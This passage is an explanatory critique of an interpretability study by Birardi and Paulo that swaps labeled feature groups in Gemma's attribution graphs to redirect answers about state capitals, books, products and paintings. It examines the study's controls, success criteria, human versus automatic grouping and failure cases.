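Birardi and Paulo use the "best combination" figures as their main result. These figures give the share of pairs for which at least one combination works, so they are higher than the success rate of any single method chosen in advance. For states, the best single combination, state and capital, worked for 43.6% of pairs at the standard strength. Choosing the best combination separately for each pair raised this to 69.8%, and also searching over strengths added another three points.

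With seven attempts, the controls would probably have done better, but not well enough to match the groups in most domains. For example, the random control for products succeeded 7.6% of the time with three sets of features. If attempts were independent, seven sets would succeed about 17% of the time, still much less than the groups' 41.7%. The groups also did better than both controls when the program always used all three kinds, so that no combination was chosen after seeing the results.

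Paintings are the exception. With all three kinds of group, the success rate was 11.1%, against 7.1% for the influence control. The control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and on those pairs even the best combinations succeeded only 16.1% of the time. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23), so the test gives little evidence that the painting groups were better than a set of influential features.

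The success rate for products is 41.7% in the main results but 50.0% in the direct comparison with the influence control. The paper says that this comparison used all 132 pairs, but its success counts fit 90 pairs, so the two rates probably describe different sets of pairs.

In the random control for states, a single random set at the standard strength reportedly succeeded 4.6% of the time, but the best of three sets, with the search, succeeded only 0.7% of the time. The best of three can't do worse than their average under the same scoring rule, so the researchers must have scored or counted these results differently. Even at 4.6% per attempt, seven independent attempts would succeed only about 28% of the time. The discrepancy therefore makes the exact size of the advantage uncertain, but doesn't cast doubt on whether there is one.

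Each control also does not rule out a possible explanation. The random features match the labeled ones in number but may have less influence, while the influential features match them in total influence but are fewer. A stricter control would use a set chosen without the labels that matches the labeled groups in both number and total influence.

### Removing an answer is easier than replacing it

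Random features were good at removing the source's answer. At the standard strength, with all three kinds of group, the answer disappeared this often:

| Domain | Labeled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| States | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three domains, the random features removed the answer more often than the labeled groups did, but they almost never produced the target's answer. An analyst could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that a group represents the right answer because suppressing the group makes that answer disappear.

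The comparison weakens the Dallas and ADAG experiments less than it may seem to. The random condition also amplified irrelevant features by a factor of 20, which could disrupt the model much more than setting a group to zero. The Dallas experiments also tested predictions about which other groups would stay active and what kind of answer would replace "Austin", which are harder to satisfy by accident.

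### Human and automatic groups

Birardi and Paulo could compare their program's groups with a person's for one graph, the hand-grouped Dallas graph on Neuronpedia. They used it as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source. Swaps using the program's groups redirected the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states, and swaps using the person's groups did so for 38. When they shuffled the person's labels among the same features, no swap succeeded.

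A difference of two states is too small to show that either set was better. Swaps using the person's groups amplified an average of 4 features, compared with about 97 for the program's, and tended to work at lower strengths.

Only the target side used the person's groups. Nobody had grouped the other 49 graphs by hand, so the program chose which source features to suppress in both conditions. The two sets were about equally good at producing "Austin" once the program had suppressed the source, but the experiment did not compare a fully human analysis with a fully automatic one.

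One target also can't show how well either method works in general, because results varied a lot by target in the full set of state swaps. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, perhaps because Gemma gives their capitals a low probability to begin with. The researchers also developed their method mainly on state capitals, and the Dallas graph was their original example, so that graph could suit the program unusually well.

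### Choosing a fair control

The Dallas experiment also included a control that amplified only the most influential features in the target graph, without dividing them into groups. The researchers ran it twice, with very different results:

| Features amplified | States redirected, first version | States redirected, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 21 most influential | 63% | 6% |
| 100 most influential | 69% | 12% |
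| 200 most influential | 82% | 2% |

In the first version of the control, the program gave the influential features the labels from probe prompting and tried the seven combinations, so the control used the grouping it was meant to test. With 200 features, this control did as well as the program's own groups, and someone who saw only that result might have concluded that grouping added nothing. The second version removed the labels and used all the chosen features at once.

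Birardi and Paulo were right to reject the first version as a control, but their change removed the information in the labels and also reduced the number of combinations from seven to one. The drop from 82% to 2% reflects both changes. To separate their effects, the researchers could divide the influential features into three random groups and try all seven combinations of those. If this did much worse than the first version, losing the labels' information would explain most of the drop.

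### Choosing what to predict

A high success rate can also reflect something other than the mechanism being tested. The most relevant test of whether Gemma uses the state to find the capital is to swap only the state groups, as the Anthropic analysts did with Texas and California. This worked for 24.1% of the state pairs at the standard strength. If a program instead amplifies features that directly promote "Sacramento", the model may produce that word whether or not it normally uses the state. The 72.8% figure includes swaps of this kind, so it measures how well the groups control the answer more than how often the two-step mechanism is correct.

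The combinations still give some information about the mechanism. For books, changing only the book groups worked for 63.3% of pairs, while changing only the character groups worked for 8.9%. Changing book and author together worked for 66.7%, but also changing the character reduced this to 5.6%. The researchers think that input features mostly represent what the model has read, and that changing them interferes with the features that produce the answer.

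A precise prediction can succeed by luck, so a single experiment can appear to support a neat but doubtful theory. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 while Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, the model output 98 with high confidence. It seemed to have used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model output 91.

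### Choosing what counts as success

Birardi and Paulo count a swap as successful if the whole target answer appears in the output, if the first token the model writes is part of that answer, or if one of the answer's main words appears anywhere in the output. They adopted this rule after checking outputs by hand and finding that a stricter one rejected many correct answers, for example because the model wrote "St. Paul" instead of "Saint Paul". They scored the controls by the same rule.

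Weak cases can also pass under the looser rule. In one swap, the source was Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* and the target was Monet's *Water Lilies*. The probability of "Claude" peaked at only about 6%, and "Georges" remained much more likely over most of the output. "Claude" was already the third most likely answer before the intervention. The swap counted as a success, although the researchers call it a hit "in name only".

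A measure based on probabilities would have different faults. When the program intervened to change the model's answer for Utah to Iowa's capital, Des Moines, the score for Des Moines rose above those of all the other capitals at the first token. The model then produced rambling text about Utah that never mentioned Des Moines. The researchers counted this as a failure, which seems right for a test of what the model writes, but someone studying only the features' immediate effect might reasonably have counted it as a success.

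### Interpreting a failure

A failed swap does not show which part of the analysis was wrong. In the Ohio case, the strength was too high, and lowering it fixed the swap. When the program ran a swap meant to change the answer from Vermont's capital to Kansas's, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not the capital. Changing the strength did not help. The researchers suspect that the "Kansas" group represented cities in Kansas in general rather than Topeka. If so, the label was too broad to predict the effect, even though the features were related to Kansas.

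Another failure involved Windows and Oculus, which Palmer Luckey founded. The program amplified the company groups for Oculus, and the model promoted "Rift", an Oculus product. The groups had probably captured the product rather than the company. People arrived at both explanations by reading individual outputs, and Birardi and Paulo call such explanations hypotheses.

They say it is unclear whether their grouping, the attribution graphs or the transcoder's features caused the lower success rates in products and paintings. Attention is another possible cause, because the graphs hold it fixed while the swaps let it change.

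They suggest three more specific reasons for the poor results with paintings. A first name such as "Claude" has many meanings unrelated to art, so amplifying its features may promote the wrong ones. The groups for the painter and the first name overlap, which makes the combinations too similar. In these graphs, 17% of the nodes were error nodes, the highest share in any domain, so more of the computation was hidden from the program. All three reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately.

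More swaps of the same kind would not show why the swaps failed. Asking for the painter's surname would show whether ambiguous first names were the problem. Having an analyst group the features in the same graphs would help test the program's grouping. If the analyst's groups worked much better, the program had probably grouped the features badly. If the analyst's groups also failed, the researchers would have more reason to suspect the graphs or the features, although the analyst might have made the same mistakes as the program.
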